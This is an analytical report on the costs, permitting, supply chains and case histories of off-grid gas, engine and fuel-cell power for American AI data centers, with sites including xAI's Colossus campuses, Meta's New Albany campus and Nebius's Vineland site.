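Ehsan reports that GE Vernova expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50 percent more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. The price varies from quarter to quarter partly because the product mix changes. Aeroderivative turbines made up a larger share of third-quarter orders, which helped push the price more than 20 percent above its late-2025 level, and the company expects a lower price in the fourth quarter.

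The 50 percent increase covers GE Vernova's equipment but not the foundations, wiring and labor that a complete plant also needs. A recent order from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company developing a turbine, suggests a hardware price of about $1,000 per kilowatt. A 50 percent increase on that price would add $500 per kilowatt, or about $13 per MWh with 20 percent overbuild and capital repaid over ten years at 10 percent. That would raise the estimate for aeroderivatives at a 1,000 MW site from $93 to about $106 per MWh. The $106 is a rough upper estimate, because GE Vernova's average covers turbines of every size and aeroderivative prices may have risen less.

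The cost per kilowatt of a whole combined-cycle plant has nearly doubled since the EIA's estimates in 2022 dollars. Most plants now under construction use turbines bought at older prices, so a developer placing a new order would pay more than those plants cost.

A developer can buy another customer's place in the queue for a turbine. In one resale that Holbrook and colleagues describe, the buyer paid 16 percent more than the original fixed price, or 46 percent more once all other costs were included. On the same assumptions, a 46 percent premium on $1,000 of hardware adds about $12 per MWh. In return, the buyer gets the turbine within about two years instead of five.

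### Ways around the queue

Pandey and colleagues observe that a supplier still taking orders, with a credible delivery date, usually wins the contract, almost regardless of the machine's other qualities. Developers have therefore bought equipment that power companies rarely use for large plants.

Renting avoids the factory wait. xAI rented its first turbines from Solaris and used 34 truck-mounted engine systems from VoltaGrid. Refurbished industrial turbines can arrive in under 12 months, and the developer Fermi America is buying some. ProEnergy rebuilds engine cores of a type used on Boeing 747s into generators with nearly the same specifications as GE Vernova's larger aeroderivative turbine. Both options depend on how many machines are available to rent or rebuild.

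New manufacturers have also entered the market. Doosan Enerbility of South Korea has contracts to deliver 12 heavy-duty turbines to the United States, including an order for xAI. Boom has sold 1.2 GW of its 42 MW turbines to the data center developer Crusoe and aims to build 200 MW in 2027 and 1 GW in 2028. Boom's order carries more risk than Doosan's because Boom was still testing its turbine in December 2025 and, although it makes its own blades, it buys its specialized metals from outside suppliers.

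The biggest shift has been toward engines. Utilities buy few of them, so data centers face less competition for factory slots. Some of the engines are very small for powering a data center. Anthropic and Meta have each signed for 300 to 500 MW from Enchanted Rock, whose units produce 0.5 MW, so each deal covers 600 to 1,000 engines.

In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues counted 12 suppliers that each had more than 400 MW of on-site generation orders from American data centers. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts. The thresholds may differ slightly, but the number of suppliers with large orders has clearly grown.

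### Why counts of on-site capacity differ

Published totals for on-site power range from about 3 GW to more than 130 GW. They count projects at different stages.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 130 GW | Rabobank, May 2026 | Announced on-site power of all kinds in the United States |
| 100 GW | BloombergNEF | Planned on-site gas plants |
| 75 GW | Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 | Binding equipment orders for AI data centers |
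| More than 20 GW | Rabobank, May 2026 | First phases with equipment, fuel and permits in place |
| 31.6 GW | Enverus | Forecast on-site generation for new industrial demand by 2030 |
| 22 to 32 GW | S&P Global, March 2026 | Forecast deployment by 2030 |
| About 3 GW | Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 | Computing capacity running on such power by the end of 2026 |

Announcing a plant costs little, so the largest totals of planned plants include many that will never get financing. A binding order is better evidence that a plant will be built, because the buyer has to pay a deposit. But some buyers have ordered turbines without having a data center site, hoping to find a customer or resell their place in the delivery queue. Holbrook and colleagues find such orders mostly for GE Vernova and Siemens turbines.

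Announced totals also miss real orders. Rabobank lists 0.8 GW of announced fuel cells, but four months later Holbrook and colleagues found 3.8 GW of orders for Bloom fuel cells. Several large buyers chose fuel cells during those four months.

Sources also differ in whether they report generator capacity or the capacity of the computers served. At the Shackelford County campus's ratio of engine capacity to computing capacity, 75 GW of generator orders would support about 46 GW of computing.

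S&P Global's forecast, which Rabobank cites, allows for permits, fuel contracts, equipment orders and realistic phasing. It implies that only 29 to 43 percent of SemiAnalysis's 75 GW, a figure outsiders can't easily check, will be running by 2030. That share is plausible for heavy-duty turbines with delivery dates after 2030, but it looks low for engines. If INNIO's output rises in a straight line to its 2030 target, it alone will build about 22 GW of engines from 2027 to 2029, though some will go to other customers. S&P Global also made its forecast before the 20 GW of orders in the second quarter. Deployment could therefore pass 32 GW, the top of the forecast range, unless permits, pipelines or labor delay a large share of projects.

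### Air permits

A gas plant generally needs an air permit before construction, and getting one can take a year or more even in Texas, according to Pandey and colleagues. How heavy the review is depends on the plant's potential to emit: the tons of each pollutant it would release if every unit ran at full output all year. For gas generators, the pollutants that matter most are nitrogen oxides (NOx) and carbon monoxide. In American short tons,

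Potential to emit = 9.66 × P × e

P is the installed capacity in megawatts and e is the emission rate in grams per kilowatt-hour. Holbrook and colleagues use an illustrative rate of 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour for equipment with pollution controls. At that rate, a 250 MW plant could emit 241 tons a year.

| Review | Threshold, tons a year | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Minor source | Below every major threshold | A state or county construction permit and at least 30 days of public comment |
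| Major source where the air meets federal standards | 250, or 100 for combined-cycle plants | Best available pollution controls, air-quality modeling and usually a year of monitoring data |
| Major source where the air fails a federal standard | 100, falling to 10 in the worst ozone areas | The lowest achievable emission rate, plus cuts of 1.1 to 1.5 tons elsewhere for each ton emitted |
| Title V operating permit | 100 | Monitoring, reporting and fees, in addition to the construction permit |

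The major-source reviews cause most of the delay. Collecting the monitoring data can take a year, and the Clean Air Act then gives regulators another year to decide once the application is complete. No one publishes national figures on how long these reviews take. The Title V permit affects the schedule less because the owner can apply for it up to 12 months after the plant starts operating.

The size at which a plant becomes a major source of NOx depends heavily on location. A plant of engines or simple turbines that emits 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour reaches the 250-ton threshold at 259 MW. In Dallas or Houston, where the threshold is 25 tons, it becomes a major source at 26 MW. States also regulate emissions below the federal thresholds, and some California districts require controls at 10 pounds a day.

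Spare generators also count toward a plant's potential emissions, even though they rarely run. A 1,000 MW site with 20 percent overbuild has a potential of about 1,160 tons a year. A developer can reduce this figure by accepting an enforceable cap on fuel or running hours, and the plant becomes a "synthetic minor" source if the cap brings it below the 250-ton threshold. Limiting the spares isn't enough for a gigawatt site. With output averaging 850 MW, the plant would still emit about 820 tons a year, so it would need an emission rate below about 0.03 grams per kilowatt-hour to stay under the threshold.

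Emissions caps also have to be enforceable in practice. New Mexico's regulators found that limits about one ton below the major-source threshold were not. If the owner later seeks to relax a cap, the plant must go through the full major-source review as though it were new.

AI training makes low emission rates harder to maintain. Modern turbines burn cleanly only above roughly half of their rated output, or about 35 percent with upgrades. A sudden drop in computing can push them below that level, where NOx and carbon monoxide emissions rise sharply, and the permit application has to account for those emissions. Batteries that smooth the load may therefore also help with the permit.

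Fuel cells avoid much of this because they don't burn the gas. In Texas, the developer of a proposed 560 MW Bloom fuel cell plant paid a $900 fee and received a standard permit in 26 days. This type of permit covers only the equipment's emissions, and a developer can get one without a tenant, financing or a gas contract.

### Temporary generators

Federal rules treat a portable engine that stays at a site for less than 12 months as a nonroad engine, which needs no stationary-source permit. This exemption helps developers who rent piston engines but not those who rent turbines. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed that a federal emission standard covers any turbine burning at least 10 million Btu an hour. At the heat rates used earlier, that is about 1 MW, so the standard covers essentially every turbine a large data center would use.

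Mississippi let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit, under a state rule for temporary units. Opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. If they win, developers could still rent turbines quickly but might have to wait a year or more for permission to run them, which would remove most of the advantage of renting.

Piston engines have a firmer legal basis for starting without a permit, but the 12-month limit is much shorter than the typical wait for a grid connection. A developer who expects to be connected in three years still needs a permanent permit within the first year.

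## What a delay costs, and how that changes the comparison

A company with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and no power for them loses about $40 million of computing a week, if an hour on one chip is worth $2.40. Those chips draw about 91 MW on average during training. If on-site power costs $50 per MWh more than grid power, the premium for a year is 91 MW × 8,760 hours × $50, or about $40 million. Cooling would add at most 17 percent to that. By this measure, starting a week earlier pays for roughly a year of the premium.

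Developers seem to agree. Jesse Cohen of the clean energy research group RMI says in Heatmap's *What Data Centers Hooking Up to the Grid Means for Clean Energy* (2026) that they are "pretty insensitive to price." But the calculation depends on what a chip-hour is worth and on whether a company that waits for the grid loses that value.

### The speed-adjusted cost

The $2.40 figure comes from Newkirk and colleagues, who add the value of lost computing to the cost of each power source. For each year before the site has power, that value is

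VLCₜ = N × p × hₜ

N is the number of chips, p is the price of a chip-hour, and hₜ is the number of hours in year t that the chips go without power. The speed-adjusted cost is then

Speed-adjusted cost = ( Σ (Cₜ + Oₜ + VLCₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ⁺⁰·⁵ ) / ( Σ Eₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ⁺⁰·⁵ )

This is the levelized cost formula with the lost computing added to the costs. Cₜ is capital spending, Oₜ is operating cost including fuel, and r is 7 percent. The extra half year in the exponent places each year's costs at mid-year. Every option ends in the same year, so a slower option loses more computing and has fewer years of output to spread its costs over.

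The price of $2.40 per chip-hour comes from an index of H100 rental rates from May 2025. Newkirk and colleagues reason that a company whose own work is worth less than that should rent its chips out instead. They consider the price the minimum value of a chip-hour for companies that only train their own models.

Newkirk and colleagues assume that solar power with batteries takes two years to build. A gas plant takes four years, because the turbine takes three years to arrive and 30 percent of the 40-month construction job, or one year, has to wait for it. Grid connections take 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state. Those times come from power plants that joined the grid, because the researchers found no systematic data on large customers.

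On these assumptions, off-grid solar with batteries and direct-current wiring is the cheapest option for a 100,000-chip site in 85 percent of U.S. locations, and the grid is cheapest in the other 15 percent. If gas plants take three years, solar is cheapest in about 55 percent of locations, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent.

The grid does best where power is cheap and the wait is short. In Georgia and East Texas, industrial power costs less than $60 per MWh and a connection takes three years. Power in Maine is not especially cheap, but the state has the country's fastest connections and some of its weakest sunshine. Upstate New York is about as cloudy, but its longer wait for a connection makes solar cheaper than grid power.

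The results for a site in southeastern Colorado, with gas at $7.70 per million Btu, show how much the adjustment matters.

| Option | Years to build | Cost before adjustment, $/MWh | Speed-adjusted cost, $/MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, direct current | 2 | 288 | 731 |
| Solar and batteries, alternating current | 2 | 374 | 819 |
| Gas turbines | 4 | 173 | 1,260 |
| Gas turbines, built faster | 2 | 162 | 650 |

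The prices in the last column are notional because they include the value of computing lost from the first day of the project. No option could be running by then, so only the differences between the prices are meaningful. Direct-current solar costs $115 more per MWh than four-year gas before the adjustment and $529 less after it. The two adjusted prices would be equal if the value of a chip-hour fell to about $0.43.

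Solar's cost advantage over the grid is less secure. In the median location, the two cost the same when a chip-hour is worth $1.61, so a one-third fall in the rental price would make the grid cheaper in about half of the country.

The two-year schedule for solar is also doubtful at large sites. Newkirk and colleagues assume that developers can get land without delay and that direct-current equipment is easy to buy, although some of the protective gear is not yet on the market. In sunny southern California, their design for a 65 MW site needs 447 MW of panels, which would cover about 1,900 acres. At the same ratio, a 1,000 MW site would need about 45 square miles.

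The same method can be used to estimate the cost of outages. Raising uptime from 90 to 99 percent saves computing worth about $200 per MWh, and raising it to 99.9 percent saves only about a tenth as much again. Newkirk and colleagues find no location where off-grid solar should aim for 99.9 percent by this measure.

The case for extra reliability is even weaker for gas engines. In the earlier 200 MW example, installing 24 engines instead of 26 saved about $5 per MWh but left the site without full power for up to 50 more hours a year. A site that is one engine short loses only a twentieth of its power. If it can switch off just the chips it can't supply, the lost computing costs roughly $1 per MWh at $2.40 per chip-hour, so the two extra engines aren't worth buying. If it had to stop all computing for those 50 hours, the loss would be about $15 per MWh.

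### What engines and fuel cells would change

Newkirk and colleagues leave engines and fuel cells to future work. This omission matters because solar's advantage over gas comes almost entirely from the four-year build time they assume for turbine plants. In the Colorado example, a gas plant finished in two years is $81 per MWh cheaper than solar, even when gas is expensive. Interpolating between the two-year and four-year results suggests that gas is cheaper at this site if the plant is running within about 27 months.

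High-speed engines usually meet that deadline, and most medium-speed engines do too, unless the air permit or the gas line takes longer. An engine plant that started after 18 months would have a speed-adjusted cost of roughly $500 per MWh, if its other costs were similar to the turbines'. The 85 percent result is therefore good evidence against waiting four years for a turbine, but it doesn't show that solar beats the gas equipment developers are now buying.

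Fuel cells can start even sooner, but at a 1,000 MW site their power costs about $21 per MWh more than power from engines, not counting any replacement stacks. Over ten years, the difference is $210 for each MWh of annual use. An H100 uses about 0.91 kW on average, so $2.40 per chip-hour is equivalent to about $2,630 per MWh. Dividing $210 by $2,630 gives 0.08 years, so fuel cells would make up their extra cost by starting about a month before engines.

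### Whose revenue the estimates count

Published estimates of what a gigawatt of AI computing earns in a year range from about $10 billion to $100 billion. The table compares them with a power premium of $50 per MWh, assuming that the equipment draws 86 percent of its maximum power on average.

| Estimate | Revenue, $ billion per GW-year | Who receives it | Days of revenue equal to a year's premium |
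|---|---|---|---|
| IREN's contract with Microsoft | 9.7 | The cloud company that owns the chips | 14 |
| Pandey and colleagues, 2025 | 10 to 12 | AI cloud companies | 11 to 14 |
| H100 rental index, May 2025 | About 20 | Whoever rents out the chips | 7 |
| Four large Nebius deals | 20 to 25 | The cloud company that owns the chips | 6 to 7 |
| Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 | 100 | The AI company that sells access to its models | 1 to 2 |

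The IREN and Nebius figures come from Modo Energy, which calculates that its $59 premium for on-site power would take 2 to 6 percent of revenue. Those percentages fit the contracts if each megawatt of computing equipment needs about another 0.15 MW for cooling, which is a reasonable allowance.

IREN's rate is equivalent to renting out an H100 for about $1.18 an hour. At that price, the grid would beat off-grid solar in more than half the locations Newkirk and colleagues studied. Long contracts may pay less than short rentals because the owner takes less risk, so the rental index could overstate what a developer with a five-year customer loses by starting late.

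The $100 billion figure is Holbrook and colleagues' estimate of what a gigawatt can earn when an AI company uses it to answer customers' requests, with gross margins above 90 percent. On that basis, they write, a $5 billion power plant pays for itself in 20 days. The 2025 estimate counts the rent that cloud companies collect, while the 2026 estimate counts the sales of the companies that pay that rent, so the roughly tenfold difference between them doesn't mean that computing became ten times more valuable.

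The higher figure helps explain why AI companies accept expensive power, but it's a poor measure of what an average site loses to a delay. Gross margins leave out the cost of research and training. A training site doesn't sell anything directly, and tens of gigawatts of new capacity would probably push prices down. Rental prices are a better guide to an ordinary site's value because they show what someone will pay to use the chips.

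### Revenue and actual loss

A sensible company would use 100,000 chips at another site or buy them later rather than leave them in a warehouse for four years. Newkirk and colleagues reply that their method doesn't require anyone to own idle chips. Any computing lost before the fastest option could start is common to all the options, so it has almost no effect on their ranking, which depends on the extra time that the slower option takes.

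That answers the objection about idle chips, but not the one about cost. The rental price has to cover the chips, the building and the staff, and a company that waits two years can postpone most of that spending. Its loss is therefore closer to two years of profit than to two years of revenue. If 80 percent of the $2.40 rental price covers costs the company can postpone, the loss is $0.48 per chip-hour.

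A delay may postpone some of the profit instead of eliminating it. Suppose a project earns the same profit every year for five years. At a 10 percent discount rate, starting two years late lowers its present value by 17 percent, or about eight months of profit. The loss is larger if rental prices fall during the wait or competitors win the customers. It is also larger if the site will keep operating with newer chips, because it can't recover the computing time lost to the delay.

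A delay costs a developer more once it has committed money. Holbrook and colleagues report that a data center with its own power plant commonly costs more than $20 million per megawatt, apparently excluding chips. Without the power plant, the cost is roughly $15 million. At a 10 percent cost of capital, a finished building that stands empty for a year costs its owner about $1.5 million per megawatt, excluding lost revenue from computing. That would cover a premium of $50 per megawatt-hour for on-site power for about four years.

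A delay costs very little if the company can install the chips at another site that has spare power. If power is scarce everywhere, moving the chips displaces other chips, and the loss remains.

### When waiting for the grid costs less

A simple break-even calculation shows how much sooner an on-site plant has to start to justify its higher price:

D = Δ × Y / v

D is the head start in years, Δ is the power premium, Y is the number of years the owner pays it, and v is the profit from computing per megawatt-hour used. The next table uses Y = 10. It leaves out discounting, which would shorten most of the times shown, and cooling, which would lengthen them slightly.

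| Profit per H100-hour | Premium of $25/MWh | Premium of $50/MWh | Premium of $75/MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.40 (all revenue counted as profit) | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
| $1.20 | 2 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| $0.48 | 6 months | 11 months | 17 months |
| $0.24 | 11 months | 23 months | 34 months |

If on-site power is available two years before the grid connection, it is cheaper than waiting in nearly every case, except when profits are low and the premium is high. If it is available only one year earlier, the decision is much closer. A developer earning $0.48 per chip-hour would be almost indifferent at a premium of $50 and should wait at $75.

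Falling rental prices could quickly move a project down the table. If the price fell from $2.40 to $1.61 and costs stayed the same, a $0.48 profit would become a loss. But a developer who expected that would have little reason to build the data center, whatever its source of power. A smaller fall that left some profit would make waiting attractive.

Expensive gas has a similar effect. At an illustrative premium of $150 per MWh, which is possible where gas costs several times the American price, a developer earning $0.48 per chip-hour needs a head start of almost three years. The American case for on-site gas therefore may not apply in much of Europe or East Asia, even where grid connections are just as slow.

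Chips and buildings can also cut the head start short. The useful part of it is

Head start = grid date − max(power plant date, building date, chip date)

Suppose the engines arrive in month 18, the building is ready in month 24 and the grid connection arrives in month 48. The head start is 24 months, and getting the engines sooner wouldn't lengthen it because the building wouldn't be ready. If the chips don't arrive until month 42, the head start shrinks to six months, and the developer with the $0.48 profit should wait for the grid unless the premium is about $25 or less. Newkirk and colleagues accept this limit and advise companies to decide when to start counting lost computing based on their own chip deliveries.

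A shortage of construction workers could make buildings the bottleneck more often. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that data center construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. On a gigawatt campus, building the power plant can take a fifth to a quarter of the workers on site at the peak of construction, so a plant meant to provide power sooner may delay the data center.

Bridge power strengthens the case for self-supply, because the owner stops paying the premium when the grid connection arrives. In the earlier engine example, writing off the whole plant over three years raises the cost of power to about $188 per MWh, or $0.17 per H100-hour. Writing it off in one year raises the cost to about $430 per MWh, or $0.39 per H100-hour. Bridge power is therefore worthwhile for a developer with a three-year wait if a chip-hour earns more than about $0.17 after all costs except electricity,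 or about $0.20 once cooling is included. Reselling the engines or keeping them as backup would lower that threshold, and a gas contract that outlasts the bridge period would raise it.

### Making the grid faster

RMI's *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026) argues that grid connections are cleaner, more affordable and can be fast enough. Cohen told Heatmap that on-site gas power costs $100 to $165 per MWh, potentially 50 to 100 percent more than grid power. That implies a grid price of about $67 to $83 per MWh. American industrial customers are paying an average of roughly $92 per MWh in 2026, and on-site power would cost 9 to 79 percent more than that.

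The claim about cost is sound for most of the country, but it won't change many developers' decisions by itself, because cheaper power rarely makes up for a two-year delay (see the break-even table). RMI's case therefore depends on whether utilities can shorten the wait.

One of its proposals is the "Power Couple," which places a new data center near an existing power plant that already has a grid connection. The developer adds solar, wind and batteries sized to meet the data center's needs, and the new generation gets fast-track approval to use that connection. RMI estimates that sites near gas plants could supply more than 50 GW of new demand this way, with 88 percent carbon-free energy on average, for less than $200 per MWh. That ceiling is well above the $95 to $125 for engines, so the proposal's main attractions are speed and lower emissions. A developer earning $0.48 per chip-hour would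 recover an extra $50 per MWh, paid over ten years, only if the Power Couple started at least 11 months sooner than engines.

Flexible connections, which let a utility hold back part of a customer's supply at the grid's busiest hours, look cheaper. With that ability, much like ERCOT's in Freestone County, the utility may be able to connect the customer before it finishes every upgrade. *Reconciling the Value of Grid Interconnection and Speed to Power*, from the electricity industry research institute EPRI, lists flexible connections as one of three alternatives where the grid is constrained, alongside bridge power and islanded operation.

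*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) models grid connections in which part of the service is conditional. Each gigawatt of data center demand with an ordinary connection adds $764 million in supply costs and requires 2.17 GW of new power plants and storage, according to a summary in the trade publication Utility Dive. Making 20 percent of the service conditional reduces that new capacity by 273 MW and saves $78 million. That is only about 10 percent of the added supply costs, so an earlier connection is probably worth far more to the developer.

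*Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says* (Saul, 2025) reports that Google funded the study. The study models data centers that switch to their own power sources instead of interrupting their computing, in response to a charge that data center flexibility is "a regulatory fiction." Switching makes flexibility more realistic for companies that value computing at thousands of dollars per megawatt-hour, but they still have to buy generators or batteries.

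Sites with flexible grid connections need far fewer generators than off-grid sites. If engines cover 20 percent of a site's peak load, cost $1,850 per kilowatt and are paid off over ten years, they add about $8 per MWh to the cost of all the power the site uses. Fuel adds little if the engines run for only a few hundred hours a year. If fully on-site power costs $50 per MWh more than grid power, the flexible connection saves about $42 per MWh. Over ten years, that saving would justify waiting almost ten months longer if the developer makes a profit of $0.48 per chip-hour, or two months if the full $2.40 is profit.

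But developers can't yet count on getting such a connection quickly. Trabish (2026) reports in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and large data center companies are still looking for common operating guidelines. Spare capacity is also shrinking, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the American grid to run out of it in 2028. A utility has a good chance of winning the customer on price if it can offer a firm connection date within a year of when on-site power would be ready. If it can offer only a place in a four-year queue, it is unlikely to win the customer unless the developer's chips or building will be late anyway.

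## What built and planned sites show

By October 2026, developers had announced more than 115 GW of behind-the-meter gas plants for American data centers. About 15.8 GW was under construction and 4.9 GW, roughly 4 percent of the total, was operating. The figures come from Cleanview, which tracks data centers and power plants and sells the data. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) cites them in a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

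Announcements have roughly doubled since February, when Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 56 GW at 46 sites. Operating capacity has also grown faster than Cleanview expected. The second edition of *Bypassing the Grid* counted about 2 GW in June and forecast 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of the year. It estimated that the total might be only 5 GW at the end of 2027 if many projects ran late, but operating capacity is already 4.9 GW. More than a third of that may be temporary turbines that xAI has agreed to remove. At the Shackelford County campus's ratio of engine capacity to computing capacity, 4.9 GW of generators would support about 3 GW of computing, which matches the SemiAnalysis forecast for the end of 2026.

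The figure of 15.8 GW under construction is harder to interpret. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June. The June report listed 1.1 GW of power plants under construction, so quadrupling would give only 4.4 GW. It also listed 7.8 GW at sites where work on the data center had started, even if no generators were visible. The 15.8 GW figure probably uses a similarly broad definition.

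Cleanview reads permits and company filings, then checks the sites on satellite images, which catches some unfounded claims. Fermi America's website describes its Project Matador in Texas as under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that the images showed no noticeable work for months. The report says this was because Fermi had no tenant and couldn't raise the money. The images also revealed a large engine plant in West Jordan, Utah, that started up with almost no press coverage. Satellite images can't show how often a plant fails or what its power costs, so the evidence on both comes from a few individual sites.

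### xAI in Tennessee and Mississippi

xAI made this approach famous in 2024 with Colossus 1 in Memphis. Utility power was years away, so the company brought in rented turbines and truck-mounted engines. The first engines arrived in June, and the first chips had power by early September. Fowlie (2026), in *Buying Time, Burning Gas*, gives the construction time as 122 days.

Thomas estimates that the same data center in Virginia would have waited until 2031 for a grid connection. Virginia has the longest queue in the country, so the comparison overstates what xAI gained in Memphis. Colossus 1 had a grid connection by July 2026, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, so its generators gave xAI a head start of at most 22 months. Even at the $0.48 profit per chip-hour used earlier, that head start is enough to justify a premium of $75 per MWh for ten years,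 and xAI needed the generators for less than two years.

The engineering was harder than xAI expected. Holbrook and colleagues report that the site's demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which twisted the turbine shafts and shortened their lives. xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries in response and had 324 MW by May 2025. It has bought about $430 million of batteries from Tesla in all.

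Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of an old power station that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. That month, Mississippi's regulator told xAI it could use the 12-month permit exemption for temporary turbines, and the company began installing them in August.

Outsiders had trouble counting the turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, alleging that the site had at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 MW. Satellite images from May showed nearly 60 turbines across the two Colossus sites. By July, state regulators had counted 69 at Southaven alone, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that this was more than double the number of turbines the company had acknowledged.

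xAI, now part of SpaceX, has since agreed with the state to remove all 69, as Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, reports. The company expects this to take a year, according to Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*. Mississippi approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines and 1.2 GW in March 2026. That is about 575 MW less than the temporary fleet, so Colossus 2 will need another source of power if it uses all of its current capacity.

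The permit dispute could also add to the cost. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that on October 30 a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's suit and ruled that the turbines don't qualify for an exemption as mobile sources. The Justice Department also tried to end the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security, but the court refused.

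The NAACP seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If each of the 27 turbines in the complaint counted as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. That is about $280 for each MWh that 495 MW of turbines could produce, almost three times the estimated cost of the power. But it is only about a tenth of the value of the computing at $2.40 per chip-hour, so even the maximum fine might not have changed the company's decision. A court order to stop the turbines would cost the company far more.

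### OpenAI and Oracle in Texas and New Mexico

The developer Crusoe is building a campus of about 1.2 GW for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. It ordered its first ten GE Vernova aeroderivative turbines in December 2024, and by January 2026 it had completed ten turbines there, totaling 360 MW. Thirteen months is close to the fastest delivery time that Rabobank gives for these turbines. Thomas reports that Crusoe plans about 1 GW of turbines at the site as bridge power for large training runs.

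OpenAI and Oracle are relying on engines at the larger campus in Shackelford County. Oracle announced its deal with the power supplier VoltaGrid in October 2025. Holbrook and colleagues describe more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, while Thomas lists 620 engines totaling 2.58 GW. The site had not started operating as of September 10, 2026, but Holbrook and colleagues expected it to start "imminently." If it started that autumn, its first power came about a year after the deal, at the fast end of the 12 to 24 months that high-speed engines usually take. Thomas expects most of the power to arrive in 2027.

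Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how permits and pipelines can offset the time saved by fast equipment delivery. In November 2025, the developer applied for permits for two gas plants, one with 54 turbines and a capacity of about 1,677 MW. Regulators received 7,155 public comments. The developer withdrew both applications on April 27, 2026, and announced the same day that it would use 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells instead. The change cut expected nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92 percent, to 37 tons a year.

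In July, the state's top land official rejected the route of the gas pipeline, and in August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the air permit proceedings. The pipeline company has delayed its start date from August 2026 to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and full power in mid-2028, if the project overcomes its remaining obstacles.

The new design may also need supercapacitors, which store small amounts of energy and release it very quickly, because fuel cells can't follow sudden load changes on their own. Holbrook and colleagues' industry contacts say that Bloom installs about two megawatts of supercapacitors for every three megawatts of fuel cells. At that ratio, Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, which Bloom may include in its price. The largest existing installation is 58 MW.

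### Meta in Ohio and Louisiana

Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio, has the best record of keeping to schedule. The local utility, AEP Ohio, signed no new data center agreements from March 2023 until July 2025. Meta also needed power soon because it was putting its chips in large tents, which were faster to build than the campus's earlier buildings had been, at two to three years each. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* reports that Meta started the five tents between April and June 2026 and that satellite images soon showed all of them built.

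The gas company Williams is supplying power from two off-grid plants, Socrates North and Socrates South, each rated at 200 MW. According to Cleanview's equipment lists, each plant has 12 Solar Turbines units, with a combined capacity of 207 MW, and three Siemens turbines. Socrates South also has 15 Caterpillar engines of about 2 MW each. Its engines and Solar units have a combined capacity about 18 percent above the plant's rated output, before counting the Siemens turbines.

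In March 2025, Williams (2025) set a target of the third quarter of 2026 for the whole Socrates project, including Socrates North. Socrates North was still unfinished in May 2026, when satellite images showed only seven turbines that looked complete. Socrates South began operating in August 2026, fully disconnected from the public grid, according to Fisher and Abi-Nader (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

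Power Magazine reported an original cost estimate of $1.6 billion for 400 MW, or $4,000 per kilowatt. The investor news summary *Williams Eyes Upstream Gas Purchase to Power $5.1B AI Data Center Platform* now gives $2 billion for 440 MW, or about $4,500 per kilowatt. Both figures are well above the $2,590 per kilowatt of peak load in the earlier engine example. Supporting infrastructure probably explains part of the difference. Williams planned a substation, and S&P Global reports that the project also needs about 20 miles of pipeline to reach two interstate gas lines.

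Entergy will supply Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana over the grid from new combined-cycle plants. The gas pipeline for those plants is due to open in February 2028 and could carry enough gas for about 6.7 GW of combined-cycle capacity, so the supply is at least on the scale of the largest off-grid projects. With gas at $4 per million Btu, fuel for combined-cycle plants would cost about $14 per MWh less than for industrial turbines like those in New Albany.

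The pipeline at Hyperion opens about 18 months after the first plant started in New Albany, but a few months before Jupiter is likely to reach full power. On-site generation was clearly faster for 200 MW in Ohio, but for more than 2 GW in New Mexico it may be no faster than building new utility plants.

### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius has more at stake in a single permit than any other company here. In September 2025, it agreed to provide Microsoft with 300 MW of computing at Vineland, New Jersey, for $17.4 billion over five years. Seven of the nine planned deliveries depended on an on-site gas plant due to start in 2026. The plant was to have 400 MW of engines, but the project struggled to get an air permit.

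If the nine deliveries are equal in size, the seven that need on-site power are worth about $225 million a month. Nebius therefore had a strong reason to find a power source that was easier to permit, and in May 2026 it signed a contract for 328 MW of fuel cells. The contract doesn't name a site, but Thomas expects the fuel cells to go to Vineland.

Work at the site proceeded without all the required permits. Satellite images revealed 62 gas generators, each about the size of a truck trailer, and in late September New Jersey fined the site's developer, DataOne, $1.1 million. The Microsoft contract, at full delivery, would bring in that much in less than three hours. Fowlie argues that fines based on pollution damage are too weak when companies value speed far more than the public does. The Vineland numbers support that argument, although the missing permit has probably cost the project much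 more than the fine.

### Reliability so far

Investors know little about how reliable off-grid sites are, according to Christian Okoye, founder of the risk analysis firm Occam Edge. Most of the plants have been running for less than two years, and owners rarely publish outage data, though a few incidents have become public.

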